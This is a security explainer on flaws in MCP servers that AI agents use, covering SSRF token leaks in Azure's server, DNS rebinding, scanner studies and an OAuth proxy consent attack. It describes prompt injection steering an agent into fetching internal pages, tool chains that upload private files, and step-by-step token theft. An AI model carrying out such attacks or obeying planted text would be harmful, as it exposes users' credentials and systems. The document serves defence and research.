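Suppose the furniture shop's assistant gets a tool for reading couriers' tracking pages. The model supplies an address, and the server fetches the page and returns its text:

```python
def read_page(url):
    return http_get(url).text
```

The shop also has a stock-control page that requires no login, because a firewall blocks outsiders. If a customer's delivery note leads the model to pass that page's address to `read_page`, the server fetches the page from behind the firewall, and the text goes into the model's prompt. The server's place on the network is a form of ambient authority. The customer still needs a way to get the text out, unless he can call the server directly and read the response.

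A server can also reach programs that accept connections only from their own machine, and developers often leave these programs without a password. This is one reason *Otto Support*, the security company Bishop Fox's series on attacking agents, warns that a single mishandled URL can let an attacker run code on a developer's laptop.

### How a cloud server gets its token

A managed identity lets a cloud server log in to other services without a stored password that could leak. The cloud platform gives the machine an identity, and an administrator grants it permissions, such as reading one database. When a program on the machine needs to use the database, it requests a short-lived token from the platform's metadata service, which has a fixed address that only that machine can reach. The program then attaches the token to its database requests.

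The metadata service doesn't distinguish between programs. *Exploiting Azure Managed Identity Tokens from IMDS*, by the security company Guardz, points out that Microsoft's version gives tokens to anything running on the machine. Anyone who obtains a token can usually use it from another machine until it expires.

An SSRF bug can leak a token in two ways. In the first, the attacker supplies the metadata service's own address, so the server fetches a token and the tool returns it as if it were a web page. GitLab's *GHSA-hv85-774v-26fg* (2026) describes this danger in auth-fetch-mcp, a page-fetching server, and lists machines on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as exposed. That list is probably too broad, because Google's and Microsoft's metadata services reject requests that lack a special header, which a simple page reader doesn't send. Amazon's newer version has a similar safeguard,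 so the danger is mainly to Amazon machines that still allow the older version.

Alternatively, the attacker can supply the address of their own web server. If the tool normally sends requests to a cloud service that requires a login, it may attach its token to this request too, and the attacker can copy the token.

### A web address in place of an Azure resource

Microsoft's Azure MCP Server could leak its own token by attaching it to a request. The server lets agents manage databases, virtual machines and other resources on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Some of its tools take a resource identifier, a path that names one resource. Microsoft's *Azure MCP Server Tools Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026), the advisory for CVE-2026-26118, explains that an attacker could submit a URL instead. The server would then send a request to that URL and might include its managed identity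 token. Snyk's *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting azure.mcp package* (2026) places the flaw in a function named `GetAvailabilityStatusAsync`, so the vulnerable tool was probably the one that reports whether a resource is available.

Code that combines a fixed address with a path from the caller can make this mistake without looking wrong. Here is what one of Python's standard functions does with a harmless pair of inputs:

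```python
urljoin("https://courier.example/track/", "1182")
# gives https://courier.example/track/1182

urljoin("https://courier.example/track/", "https://example.org/")
# gives https://example.org/
```

The function works correctly both times, because it follows the rules browsers use for links, where a full address replaces the current one. A developer who assumes the result always starts with the courier's domain will send requests to the wrong place. Microsoft wrote the Azure server in C#, and its code may have built the address differently. Either way, checking the finished address before attaching the token would prevent the leak.

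The flaw affected the test versions of 2.0.0 and version 1.0.0 of the server, whose release Microsoft (2025) announced that October. Microsoft fixed it in versions 1.0.2 and 2.0.0-beta.17. Snyk lists slightly earlier versions as fixed, but it is safer to rely on Microsoft's numbers. The CVSS score is 8.8, partly because an attacker needs only low privileges and no action by another user. Microsoft knew of no exploitation when it published the advisory on March 10, 2026.

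A stolen token carries the permissions of the server's managed identity and, as Microsoft stresses, no administrator rights beyond them. The harm therefore depends on what that identity is allowed to do. The furniture shop's identity might only be able to read delivery photos, or it might be able to manage everything the shop runs on Azure. In the second case, the attacker can manage all of it too, using Azure commands that none of the server's tools offer. Each token normally works for only one service and soon expires, but the attacker can repeat the request to get a new one until the shop installs the fix.

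David (2026), in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*, reports that an attacker exploited a flaw in the MCP server of Mittwald, a German web host, to read the session tokens of customers who used it. The attacker then used the tokens to compromise 56 customer projects. The flaw may not have been SSRF, but in either case an attacker with a valid token doesn't need the password.

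### Token Security's separate report

About two weeks after Microsoft's advisory, Token Security, which sells protection for the identities that programs use, described another attack on the Azure server in *MCPwned* (2026). The attack involved a tool that ran the Azure command line, a program for managing Azure with typed commands. The tool accepted whatever arguments the model wrote.

Ariel Simon, the researcher, first tried command injection. It failed because the server passed the arguments directly to the Azure program without a shell, as Anthropic's Git server did with Git. But the Azure program has an ordinary function that downloads a file and saves it wherever the user chooses. Simon used this function to replace a script that the machine runs automatically, which let him run code there and read the server's Azure credentials. The server also accepted calls over the network without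 a login, so an attacker didn't need to mislead a model. Simon had first used a model to make the calls, but it was slow and inconsistent, so he wrote a script to send them instead.

The first-hand accounts indicate that this attack is not CVE-2026-26118. Microsoft describes the CVE as involving a request to a malicious URL and credits its employee Daniel Santos. Simon describes running code through the command-line tool, and Token Security gives no CVE number. PolicyLayer's *Azure MCP Server*, a page from a company that sells controls for tool calls, treats the attack and the CVE as the same.

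The dates also rule it out. Token Security says that after Simon's report, Microsoft removed the network connection method he had used. Microsoft's *CHANGELOG* (2025) records that removal in version 0.4.0, on July 15, 2025, and attributes it to the MCP standard dropping the method. CVE-2026-26118 affects only version 1.0.0 and later, which came out months later.

PolicyLayer states that the March 2026 patch removed the open connection method and the command-line tool. Someone who runs version 1.0.0 and finds neither in their copy could conclude that it needs no patch, but it would still leak its token.

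Another report from March 2026 is easy to confuse with both. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Microsoft Azure MCP AzureCliService Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes a command injection flaw, scored 9.8, in a component named azure-cli-mcp. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors, reported the flaw to Microsoft in September 2025, and Microsoft rated it "Moderate". The advisory lists no fix, so anyone running the component should keep it off networks that strangers can reach.

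| Report | Cause | What an attacker needs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-26118 (Microsoft) | The server sends its token to a URL the attacker chose | Low-level access | Version 1.0.2 or 2.0.0-beta.17 |
| Token Security | A tool runs any Azure command | A network connection to the server | Microsoft removed the tool and the open connection method |
| Zero Day Initiative | Command injection in azure-cli-mcp | A network connection to the component | No fix listed |

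### The same mistake at Google, JPMorgan and three others

In October 2026, the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin announced that five organisations had fixed SSRF flaws he had reported in their MCP servers: Google, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital agency DINUM and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives details of several cases.

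Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases includes a tool that sends requests to a web service the developer has chosen. The model supplies only part of the path, which the toolbox cleaned. But the toolbox also followed redirects, replies from a web service that point the client to another address, without checking where they led. Google's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026) explains that a crafted path could therefore send the request to an internal machine. The record scores the flaw 8.0, lists versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 as affected and credits Mohiuddin.

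JPMorgan's server for searching documentation had two tools that fetched pages. One checked the address against a list of permitted domains, but the other fetched any URL it received. The bank had adapted this component from an AWS project that never fetched the caller's URL, so the bank's developers introduced the flaw.

DINUM's server searches France's national open-data platform, and it fetched URLs that came with the data. An attacker might have been able to plant a URL on the platform without writing to the agent. data.gouv.fr's *datagouv-mcp* offers a public copy of the server with no access restrictions. The datasets are public, so the flaw mainly endangered whatever else the server could reach.

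Mohiuddin had argued in May that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no code or owner in common would all produce it. The five cases fit that prediction, JPMorgan's especially well. They are much weaker evidence of how often teams make the mistake, because that also depends on how many servers he examined without finding it. Google's own record confirms one case, but Stanciuc relies largely on Mohiuddin's account for the others. According to Mohiuddin, five US federal servers, including one for Veterans Affairs claims, still had unresolved findings in October.

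### Checking where an address leads

A tool that reads arbitrary web pages can't have a list of every permitted site, so developers usually try to block internal addresses. This is difficult because the model supplies a name, such as `courier.example`, and the server looks up the IP address to connect to in the Domain Name System (DNS). Whoever owns the name chooses that address and can make it an internal one.

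The web search server mcp-searxng compared the host name with a list of forbidden names and private addresses but never looked up the address it led to. GitLab's *GHSA-mrvx-jmjw-vggc* (2026) explains that an attacker could use a public name that leads to a private address. A server for CKAN, a type of open-data portal, had a similar weakness. Its developers added a host name check after an SSRF flaw, but OSV's *CVE-2026-53509* (2026) describes a possible way around that check.

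Looking up the name before checking it helps, but a server that looks it up again to connect can get a different answer:

```python
# Unsafe: connect() looks the name up a second time
if is_public(lookup(host)):
    connect(host)

# Safer: the server connects to the address it checked
ip = lookup(host)
if is_public(ip):
    connect(ip)
```

In DNS rebinding, an attacker's domain resolves to a public address when the server checks it and to a private one when the server connects. GitLab also calls the mcp-searxng flaw DNS rebinding, but an attacker there didn't need to change the address, because the server never checked what the domain resolved to.

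*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Mohiuddin, writing as Syed, 2026) would require servers to check the IP address when they connect. It also advises them not to follow redirects by default, and to repeat the check for each redirect they do follow. It is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the body that sets internet standards, so it is not binding. The advice is sound, though, and following it would have caught the redirect in Google's toolbox.

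A server can have both kinds of check and still be vulnerable if the checks are faulty. On December 2, 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) listed an SSRF flaw in mcp-fetch-server with a score of 9.2. The flaw was in the two functions that validated the URL and the IP address it resolved to. Version 1.2.0 fixes it.

For this reason, Syed also recommends limiting the server's outgoing connections at the operating system or container level. A firewall rule covers every tool on the server, including one whose developers forgot the check, as happened at JPMorgan. But the rule is only as strict as its list of permitted destinations, and a developer who runs a server on a laptop is unlikely to write one.

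### When the attacker's address is public

Blocking internal addresses would not have prevented CVE-2026-26118, because an attacker's web server can have an ordinary public address. The defences work differently against the two kinds of leak:

| Defence | Server fetches a token from the metadata service | Server attaches its token to a request to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Block internal addresses | Prevents the leak | No effect |
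| Block the metadata service | Prevents the leak | Works only by stopping the server from getting a token |
| Allow only listed destinations | Prevents the leak | Prevents the leak if the attacker controls no listed address |
| Attach the token only to requests for its intended service | No effect | Prevents the leak |
| Give the identity few permissions | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

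SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-26118* suggests blocking the metadata service where the server doesn't need it. An Azure server that logs in with a managed identity normally does need it, so the advice rarely suits the installations this flaw put at risk. It suits the furniture shop's page reader much better, because a tool that reads tracking pages doesn't need cloud permissions.

A list of permitted destinations is practical for a server that connects to a limited set of services. Weaviate fixed its flaw by restricting one setting to Google's hosts, and Microsoft's *Announcing Azure MCP Server 2.0 Stable Release for Self-Hosted Agentic Cloud Automation* (2026) lists stronger endpoint validation. The entries have to be precise because anyone can rent storage on Azure. In Simon's attack, the malicious file came from an Azure storage address, so a rule that trusted Microsoft's whole storage domain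 would have let it through.

### Whose permissions the token carries

Giving the server an identity with few permissions limits what an attacker can do with a stolen token, even if every address check fails. This is hard when the server does many jobs. Version 2.0 of the Azure server has 276 tools for 57 Azure services. Token Security points out that when a whole organisation shares one server identity, that identity needs permissions for the work of developers, engineers and administrators, so it probably has too many. A company could instead run several servers, each with a few tools and only the permissions those tools need. Hiding tools from the agent isn't enough, because an attacker can use a stolen token without them.

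Microsoft also supports on-behalf-of login in version 2.0, so that the server acts with the signed-in user's permissions. A dishonest employee would then gain nothing by stealing a token, since it would carry only his own permissions. But if text in a customer's delivery note triggered the same kind of leak while an administrator was using the assistant, the customer could receive a token with the administrator's permissions. For the furniture shop, a managed identity that can read only order records would be safer.

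## How common these bugs are in published and running servers

The Azure, Google and JPMorgan cases show that well-funded teams make these mistakes, but not how often. Akamai's review and Mohiuddin's reports don't show how often either. Six studies from 2026 give both a sample and a count, but their results range from about one flaw per 376 repositories to weaknesses in 86% of them, mostly because the researchers examined different servers and defined bugs differently.

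### Tracing input to a dangerous operation

The scan that found the Bytebot flaw covered 39,884 public repositories. Sun and colleagues started with 47,647 GitHub repositories that matched MCP keywords, then removed clients, forks and documentation and kept the servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript.

Their program, VIPER-MCP, begins with taint analysis, which traces a value from the place where an outsider can set it (the source) to an operation that could do harm (the sink). Suppose the furniture shop has a tool for reading staff notes:

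```python
def read_note(name):              # source: the caller chooses the name
    path = "/shop/notes/" + name  # the name becomes part of a path
    return open(path).read()      # sink: the program opens that file
```

The analysis follows `name` into `path` and then into `open` without running the code. The code never checks that the path stays inside the notes folder, so the analysis raises an alert for path traversal, a bug that lets input reach files outside the intended folder. If the code checked the path first, as Anthropic's Git server now does, the analysis should not raise an alert. VIPER-MCP looks for 367 sinks, all of them functions that run commands, send web requests or handle files.

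An alert does not confirm a flaw, because the analysis can miss a check or flag code that an agent would never reach. VIPER-MCP therefore starts the server, connects an agent to it and has a model write requests to trigger the flaw and revise them after each failure. Sun and colleagues counted a flaw only when the attacker's value reached the sink and had a visible effect. They confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws this way, 67 of which had CVE numbers when they published in May 2026.

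The scan covered command injection, SSRF and path traversal, so it would not have found SQL injection or a missing login. It also excluded tools meant to run commands. Some servers won't start without outside services that an automated scan can't supply, and VIPER-MCP can't confirm flaws in those servers.

The count also depends on the model used. Of 130 servers with known flaws, VIPER-MCP triggered a flaw in 120 with GPT-5.4, but in at most 88 with various combinations of five weaker models. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the attacks, the total was at most two, because that model usually refused.

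The 120 successes give a miss rate of 7.7%, which is too low because VIPER-MCP had itself discovered the flaws in 67 of the 130 servers. Sun and colleagues attribute the ten misses to types of bug that the program doesn't look for, so all ten must be among the other 63 servers, which makes the miss rate there 16%. The researchers had also managed to run all 63. VIPER-MCP must have missed a larger share in the full scan, where many servers probably wouldn't start.

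### Testing a tool against its own description

*ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) instead treats an MCP tool's description, which helps the model decide when to use the tool, as a specification to test the code against. If the shop's developers describe `read_note` as reading a note from the notes folder, the tool should refuse any path that leads elsewhere.

The paper's program, also called ToFu, has a library of 74 checks. A model reads the tool's description and picks the checks that fit, such as one for paths or one for web addresses. ToFu then fuzzes the tool, which means calling it with many unusual arguments, and monitors the results. For Python servers, it also monitors which files the tool opens. Most fuzzers look for crashes, but `read_note` wouldn't crash when given a bad path. It would return the wrong file and report success.

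ToFu calls each tool directly, without having to mislead an agent first. The researchers reason that an attacker's text can shape any argument a model writes, so a tool should handle every argument safely. Using the tool's description also avoids false alarms about tools meant to run code. ToFu called one such tool more than 2,000 times without raising an alert, because the tool's description says it takes code. A vague description gives ToFu less to test against, though some checks run on every tool.

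ToFu flagged 508 possible bugs. The researchers reviewed them by hand, rejected 103 and merged 152 duplicates, which left 253 bugs in 118 of the 273 servers. These bugs affect 343 tools, since several tools can share the same faulty code. The servers contain 3,405 tools, but only about 1,500 ran in the repeat tests, so dividing 343 by 3,405 does not give a failure rate.

| Type of bug | Number | What goes wrong |
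|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 | The tool returns the caller's text unencoded, so a web page showing the result could run it as a script |
| Path traversal | 64 | The tool reaches files outside its intended folder |
| Log injection | 58 | The caller's text can add a false entry to the server's log |
| SSRF | 7 | The tool sends a request to an address it should refuse |
| Data exfiltration | 5 | The tool sends out data that it should keep private |
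| Command injection | 3 | The caller's text runs as a command |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 | The tool fails to delete a file |

About two-thirds of the bugs are reflected output or log injection, which usually do less harm than the flaws in the Git or Azure servers. The path traversal bugs are more worrying. During the tests, one server deleted files outside its folder on the researchers' machine, and another closed terminal sessions it hadn't opened.

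These servers probably have more bugs than the 253 found. ToFu normally spent one minute on each tool, and it found 22 of those bugs only when the researchers let it run longer.

### Why 106 in 39,884 and 118 in 273 don't conflict

The first figure is 0.27% and the second is 43%. Ananto and colleagues also ran VIPER-MCP on their own 273 servers, which helps to show where the difference comes from:

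| What the researchers counted | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws VIPER-MCP confirmed in the large scan | 106 in 39,884 repositories | 0.27% |
| Servers where VIPER-MCP confirmed a flaw | 11 of 273 | 4% |
| Servers where VIPER-MCP's taint analysis raised an alert | 48 of 273 | 18% |
| Servers where ToFu found a verified bug | 118 of 273 | 43% |

The rate rises from 0.27% to 4% mainly because the two studies chose servers differently. The large scan included almost anything on GitHub that looked like an MCP server, including broken servers, which add to the total but can't produce a confirmed flaw. Ananto and colleagues started with 13,875 records and kept only repositories that had at least ten stars, were in the right languages, could be built and run, and completed at least one tool call successfully.

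Four of the 11 confirmed flaws were in tools meant to run code, which Sun and colleagues' rules exclude. The remaining seven are 2.6% of the working servers, a higher rate than in the large scan. But they are only 0.05% of the 13,875 records that Ananto and colleagues started with, which is lower than the scan's rate, so the comparison depends on which total is used.

The rise from 4% to 18% reflects a difference in the standard of proof. An alert requires only a path through the code, but a confirmed flaw also requires an agent to send a harmful value along that path. On one server, the taint analysis flagged an SSRF bug that ToFu also found, but VIPER-MCP's agent called the tool with an ordinary public address, so it did not confirm the bug.

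Most of the remaining gap comes from different definitions of a bug, since VIPER-MCP doesn't look for reflected output or log injection. ToFu also sends hostile values itself instead of relying on a model to pass them on.

Neither percentage is the share of all MCP servers that are vulnerable. The 43% applies to servers that work without an account or a database, because most of the others dropped out of the sample. One server for managing websites stayed in the sample, but 122 of its 123 tools never returned a successful result because they couldn't log in. ToFu therefore did the least testing on servers that hold valuable credentials, where bugs can do the most damage.

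### Reports that nobody has confirmed

Some studies report far larger numbers because they count a scanner's output before anyone has checked it. For *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools between April and July 2025. Their program breaks each tool's code into relevant pieces, asks a model to find routes from untrusted input to a harmful operation, and filters the answers. It produced 27,123 reports.

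The researchers then tried to reproduce the 150 reports from a sample of 100 servers and succeeded with 124 (83%). Some of the other 26 may also be real, since a few needed an account or storage service that the researchers didn't have.

Zha and colleagues warn against using their totals to measure how common vulnerabilities are. Applying 83% to the full total would give more than 22,000 real flaws, but the sample probably contains too few of the servers that generate the most reports. It averaged 1.5 reports per server, compared with 2.7 in the full collection. Zha and colleagues also define a vulnerability more broadly than VIPER-MCP or ToFu, counting any tool that runs whatever command it receives, even if that is its purpose.

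Almost a third of the reports involve a chain of two or more tools on the same server, similar to the attack that combined Anthropic's Git and filesystem servers. In one confirmed chain, a browser tool opened an attacker's page, clicked its upload button and uploaded a private file. The tool's developers first called the report out of scope, then about two weeks later fixed how the tool handled file paths. The researchers could not cause the same harm with the last tool alone in any of the sample's 19 confirmed chains, so a scanner that examines one tool at a time would have missed them all.

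Zha and colleagues also ran other scanners on the 100 servers. Semgrep, a widely used scanner that matches code against fixed rules, produced 141 reports, of which only 27 were real. It often flagged dangerous functions that no attacker could reach. The strict filters in Zha and colleagues' own program removed 44 real flaws along with 325 false or unproven reports. With the filters off, the program made 519 reports, of which 168 were real.

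In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) ran three scanners on 222 Python servers with more than 100 stars each. The scanners reported at least one weakness in 191 servers (86%) and 15,962 findings in total. The researchers did not measure how many of the findings were real. For one scanner, a model drafted the 54 search rules and the researchers refined them until they ran without errors, but running without errors doesn't show that the rules detect the right weaknesses.

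The most common finding, at 30%, was missing authorization, meaning code that acts without checking what the caller is allowed to do. The missing check may be deliberate in a server that runs on one person's laptop, because the operating system already controls who can start the server.

Kumar and colleagues also rate two-thirds of the 191 servers as high or very high risk. They base the ratings on general information about each type of weakness, such as how severe its consequences usually are, and not on what a particular server can access. The weakness behind confused deputies scores only 5 out of 100. The researchers acknowledge that this may understate the danger. It surely does, given what Hardy's compiler and the Supabase agent did with their permissions.

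Two methods that flag similar numbers of servers may flag different ones. On Ananto and colleagues' 273 servers, a code review by the model Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 119 and ToFu flagged 118, but only 71 servers were on both lists. At least one of the six methods they compared flagged 206 servers, or 75%, but that figure includes many unconfirmed alerts, some of which are about faulty documentation, not security.

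### Live servers and missing logins

Published code doesn't show how people configure the servers they run. For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched the public internet for MCP servers four times in July 2026, using eleven sources such as server directories and internet-wide scans. The searches found 640 servers, and Padilla tested 414 of them with a program that sends trial requests to each tool. After checking the results by hand, Padilla reported 68 vulnerabilities to the developers. The paper lists 19 as public and 49 as confidential while the developers work on fixes.

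One public case is an SQL injection bug in a document-search server. A test input made the response much larger than normal, which showed that the input had changed the query. The developer has fixed the bug.

In another case, a page-fetching tool took 11.9 seconds to respond when given the address of Amazon's metadata service, compared with 0.3 seconds for another address. Padilla concludes that the server could reach the service and that its cloud credentials were therefore accessible. The delay suggests that the tool tried the address, but a metadata service normally answers almost instantly, so the wait could equally mean that nothing was there. Either way, the check was missing, and the developer has since limited the tool to approved sites.

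In the paper, 380 of the 414 tested servers (91.8%) had no OAuth, but that figure includes servers that use API keys or fixed tokens. The sample also inflates it, because Padilla tested only servers that could be reached without logging in, which excluded any server that enforced OAuth from the first request. The third search gives a better measure of openness. Of the 464 servers it found, 106 (23%) let anyone call their tools without a credential.

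Some of those 106 are probably open on purpose, as the French government's open-data server is. Missing authentication is much harder to defend when a tool can run commands. Across the 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 tools whose names and descriptions suggested they would run commands without a credential. A few may run in disposable containers where strangers can do little harm, but the rest would let anyone control the machine.

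Padilla blames default settings more than careless developers. MCP began mainly as a way to connect programs on one machine, where the operating system controls access. Support for network connections came later, and the standard tools for building servers don't require a login by default. Marketplaces do little to catch the resulting mistakes. The security company OX found no marketplace vetting across 15,465 listed servers, according to The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026). Some listings pointed to expired domains, which anyone could register to receive the calls agents send there.

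These counts also go out of date quickly. Three days after the third search, 193 of the 464 servers had disappeared. Some were probably short-lived experiments, but a developer can put the same faulty code back online at a new address, where a warning about the old address won't help.

### Counting published CVEs

The CVE catalogue should contain fewer false alarms than a scanner's output, because somebody has usually examined each flaw before publishing it. In *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, He, Patel and Wang (2026) searched the catalogue for MCP flaws published from January 2025 to February 2026. They found 119 records and kept 24. Most of the others used "MCP" to mean something else, such as a type of chip packaging.

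Of the 24 flaws, 11 were in servers, 8 in clients and 5 in the software kits that developers use to build both. He and colleagues trace 18 of the 24 to code that didn't check its input properly. Command injection, path traversal and other ways to run code account for 16.

He and colleagues rate 21 of the 24 flaws as critical or high, and suggest this is because MCP servers often have access to files and databases. Another likely reason is that researchers put more effort into reporting serious flaws. The ratings are also doubtful. He and colleagues label as critical all three flaws that Cyata reported in the Git server, which requires a score of at least 9.0, but NVD scores only one of them that high, and GitHub none.

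Twenty-four is also a small part of what was public by mid-year. Sun and colleagues collected 63 servers with published CVEs from 2025 and 2026 for their test set, in addition to their own discoveries.

### SQL injection remains uncounted

None of the six studies gives a reliable rate for SQL injection:

| Study | What the researchers examined | SQL injection |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 repositories | Excluded |
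| Ananto and colleagues | 273 working servers | None found |
| Padilla | 414 live servers | At least one confirmed |
| Zha and colleagues | 10,121 servers | No separate count |
| Kumar and colleagues | 222 popular Python servers | About 1,070 unconfirmed findings |
| He and colleagues | 24 CVE records | Not among the types listed |

ToFu found no SQL injection bugs in this sample, although it watches for SQL and about 20% of the Python repositories and 15% of the JavaScript ones contain code that runs it. This is weak evidence about servers with a working database, because a server that can't connect to its database will usually return an error before an injection bug can do anything.

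Kumar and colleagues' findings suggest the opposite, but review could show that many of them are false positives. If their scanners were only as accurate as Semgrep was in Zha and colleagues' sample, about 200 of the 1,070 findings would be real bugs. That would still be a lot for 222 servers, though a few servers might account for most of them. To get a better estimate, researchers would need to connect a random sample of database servers to test databases and try to exploit each suspected bug.

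### What attackers have actually done

Most of the known attacks on MCP servers are demonstrations by researchers. The Supabase, GitHub and Git server attacks all ran on test systems or the researchers' own accounts. VIPER-MCP confirmed that 106 flaws can be exploited, but not that anyone has exploited them. There is also some evidence of real attacks, though less.

eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (September 2026) reported that the security company Wiz recorded live attacks on honeypots, decoy systems set up to attract attackers. The honeypots imitated MCP servers and LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to different AI models. Attackers ran commands, stole credentials, tried to mine cryptocurrency and used prompt injection.

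This is good evidence that attackers look for exposed MCP servers, which makes the open servers in Padilla's searches more worrying. It doesn't show how many real servers attackers have broken into, because a honeypot has no real users or data. Honeypots are also better at detecting strangers who connect directly than hostile text in a support ticket, which has an effect only when an agent reads it.

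The clearest reported case with real victims is still the breach at the web host Mittwald, though the flaw behind it may not have been an injection bug.

Attackers also publish malicious servers. *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (The Hacker News, December 2026) describes servers that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges. On Windows, they installed one program that steals data and another that tampers with the clipboard, where people often copy payment addresses. The malware started before the agent's first tool call, so the attackers needed neither prompt injection nor a bug, and checking the tool's arguments would not have stopped them.

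Attacks through an agent are harder to count because, as in the Supabase demonstration, the resulting calls look like normal work in the logs.

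## The MCP authorization rules: whose token a server may accept and use

Many of the servers in Padilla's searches didn't require a login. A login lets an MCP server identify its callers, but the server still has to decide whether a caller's token was meant for it and whose permissions to use at its back end. The MCP standard has had explicit rules on both since June 2025. They tie each token to one service and each approval to one program, and are meant to prevent confused deputies like Hardy's compiler, which had no way to specify whose authority it was using for a given file.

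### What an access token records

The rules build on OAuth. Suppose an employee connects the furniture shop's assistant to the shop's order server. The assistant's client program sends the employee's browser to an authorization server, which handles the shop's logins. This server shows the employee a consent page listing the permissions the client requests, called scopes, such as reading orders. If the employee agrees, the authorization server sends the browser back to the client's web address with a short-lived code, and the client exchanges the code for an access token. The token carries the approved scopes and an expiry time. It should also name its audience, the service that may accept it. The Model Context Protocol requires the client to attach the token to every request.

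### A token meant for another service

The shop's staff also use a rota planner that an outside company runs, and they log in to it through the same authorization server. The planner therefore holds a token for each employee. If somebody at that company sends one of these tokens to the order server, its signature is genuine and it names a real employee. A server that checks only those two things will treat the request as the employee's own. In simplified form, the missing check is short:

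```python
claims = read_token(token)    # checks the signature and expiry time
if claims["audience"] != "https://orders.shop.example":
    reject("This token is for another service")
```

Since its June 2025 version, the Model Context Protocol (2025) has required servers to check that each token they receive was issued for them. That version also forbids token passthrough, in which a server forwards the client's token to its back end.

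Passthrough creates security risks, even though it lets the back end apply the user's own permissions instead of those of a powerful shared account. The token has to work at both the MCP server and the back end, so anyone who steals it from the server can use it at the back end too. A client can also take the token straight to the back end and avoid any limits the MCP server applies. Model Context Protocol's security guidance adds that the back end's logs may show the wrong source for a request, which makes an attack harder to investigate.

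The server must get a separate token from the back end's authorization server. That token can still carry the user's permissions, as it does in Microsoft's on-behalf-of flow.

At least one published server used token passthrough by default. *ADR-005*, a design record for the Nextcloud MCP server, which connects agents to the Nextcloud file-sharing platform, lists that default under "Current Vulnerability" and proposes replacing it with token exchange.

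When the client requests a token, it must also name the server it wants to use, in a field called `resource`. A malicious server can still receive a token, but that token names the malicious server as its audience, so the order server will refuse it. The June 2025 changelog describes this more broadly, as preventing malicious servers from obtaining access tokens (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The protection works only if the authorization server supports the field and writes the audience into the token, but clients must send the field either way.

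### An approval that covers the wrong program

Some MCP servers are proxies that connect many client programs to one outside service, such as a courier's API. The courier's authorization server may not let unknown programs register themselves. The proxy therefore registers once and uses the same client ID for everybody. Meanwhile the proxy lets any MCP client register with it automatically, through a process called dynamic client registration. An attacker can exploit this arrangement as follows:

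1. An employee connects through the proxy and approves it on the courier's consent page. The courier's authorization server stores a cookie in the employee's browser to remember the approval.
2. The attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives the attacker's own web address as the place to send codes.
3. The attacker sends the employee a link that starts a login for the new client.
4. The employee clicks it, and the proxy sends the browser on to the courier's authorization server under the shared client ID.
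5. The courier's authorization server finds the cookie and skips the consent page.
6. The proxy completes the login by sending a code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can use the courier's API as the employee.

The employee approved the proxy for one client, and the proxy used that approval for another. This makes the proxy a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, because it has authority from several sources and doesn't track which one it is using.

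Two common OAuth safeguards don't stop this attack. One requires the server to send codes only to an address that the client registered, but the attacker's address is registered. The other, PKCE, requires the client to create a secret at the start of the login and prove it has that secret when it exchanges the code. This stops a thief who intercepts someone else's code, but here the attacker started the login and has the secret.

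The proxy can prevent this attack by asking for consent itself. MCP requires it to keep a list of the clients each user has approved and to check that list before sending the user to the outside service. The proxy's consent page must show the client's name, the scopes and the address that will receive the code. The address matters most, because an attacker who registers a client can choose a reassuring name. The proxy must also store the cookie that tracks the login only after the user agrees. Otherwise, an attacker can craft a link that bypasses the consent page.

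The standard is now replacing dynamic registration with metadata documents. A client's ID is now a web address, and the document at that address gives the client's name and the addresses where it receives authorization codes. An attacker can no longer claim another company's web client, but can still publish a document for their own client. A proxy that accepts any document and shares one client ID would therefore have the same flaw. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires separate consent for each "dynamically registered client", which a developer could read as exempting clients that use metadata documents. It is safer to follow the broader rule in the security guidance, which requires consent for every client.

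Metadata documents also create another opportunity for SSRF, because the authorization server has to fetch a web address supplied by a stranger. The standard advises developers to consider that risk. The server also can't use the documents to verify which program on a user's computer is receiving the authorization code, so a malicious program there could pose as a legitimate client.

### Five versions in under two years

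The *Overview* (2024) from the Model Context Protocol's first release leaves authentication and authorization out of the core standard and allows clients and servers to agree on their own methods.

| Version | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 5, 2024 | No rules |
| March 26, 2025 | Adds optional rules based on OAuth 2.1 |
| June 18, 2025 | Requires audience checks, forbids passthrough and requires proxies to get consent for each client |
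| November 25, 2025 | Lets servers ask for more scopes as needed and recommends metadata documents |
| July 28, 2026 | Requires clients to check which authorization server sent a response, and deprecates dynamic registration |

The March 2025 version of Model Context Protocol made the consent flaw more likely. It described a server that logs in to an outside service as a client and issues its own tokens to MCP clients, and it strongly recommended dynamic registration. A developer who built such a server with dynamic registration and used one client ID with the outside service met most of the conditions for the attack. The text required these servers to "consider security implications of token chaining" but did not mention separate consent for each client. It also required servers to validate tokens under the general OAuth rules, without specifying the audience check.

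The November 2025 version addressed tokens with too many permissions. A client can now start with a few scopes. If a call needs more, the server refuses it and lists the missing scopes, and the client asks the user to approve a new token. Whether this reduces permissions depends on the server's developers. If the server doesn't specify scopes at the first login, the standard advises the client to request everything on the server's published list. If that list includes every scope the server has, clients will usually end up with all of them.

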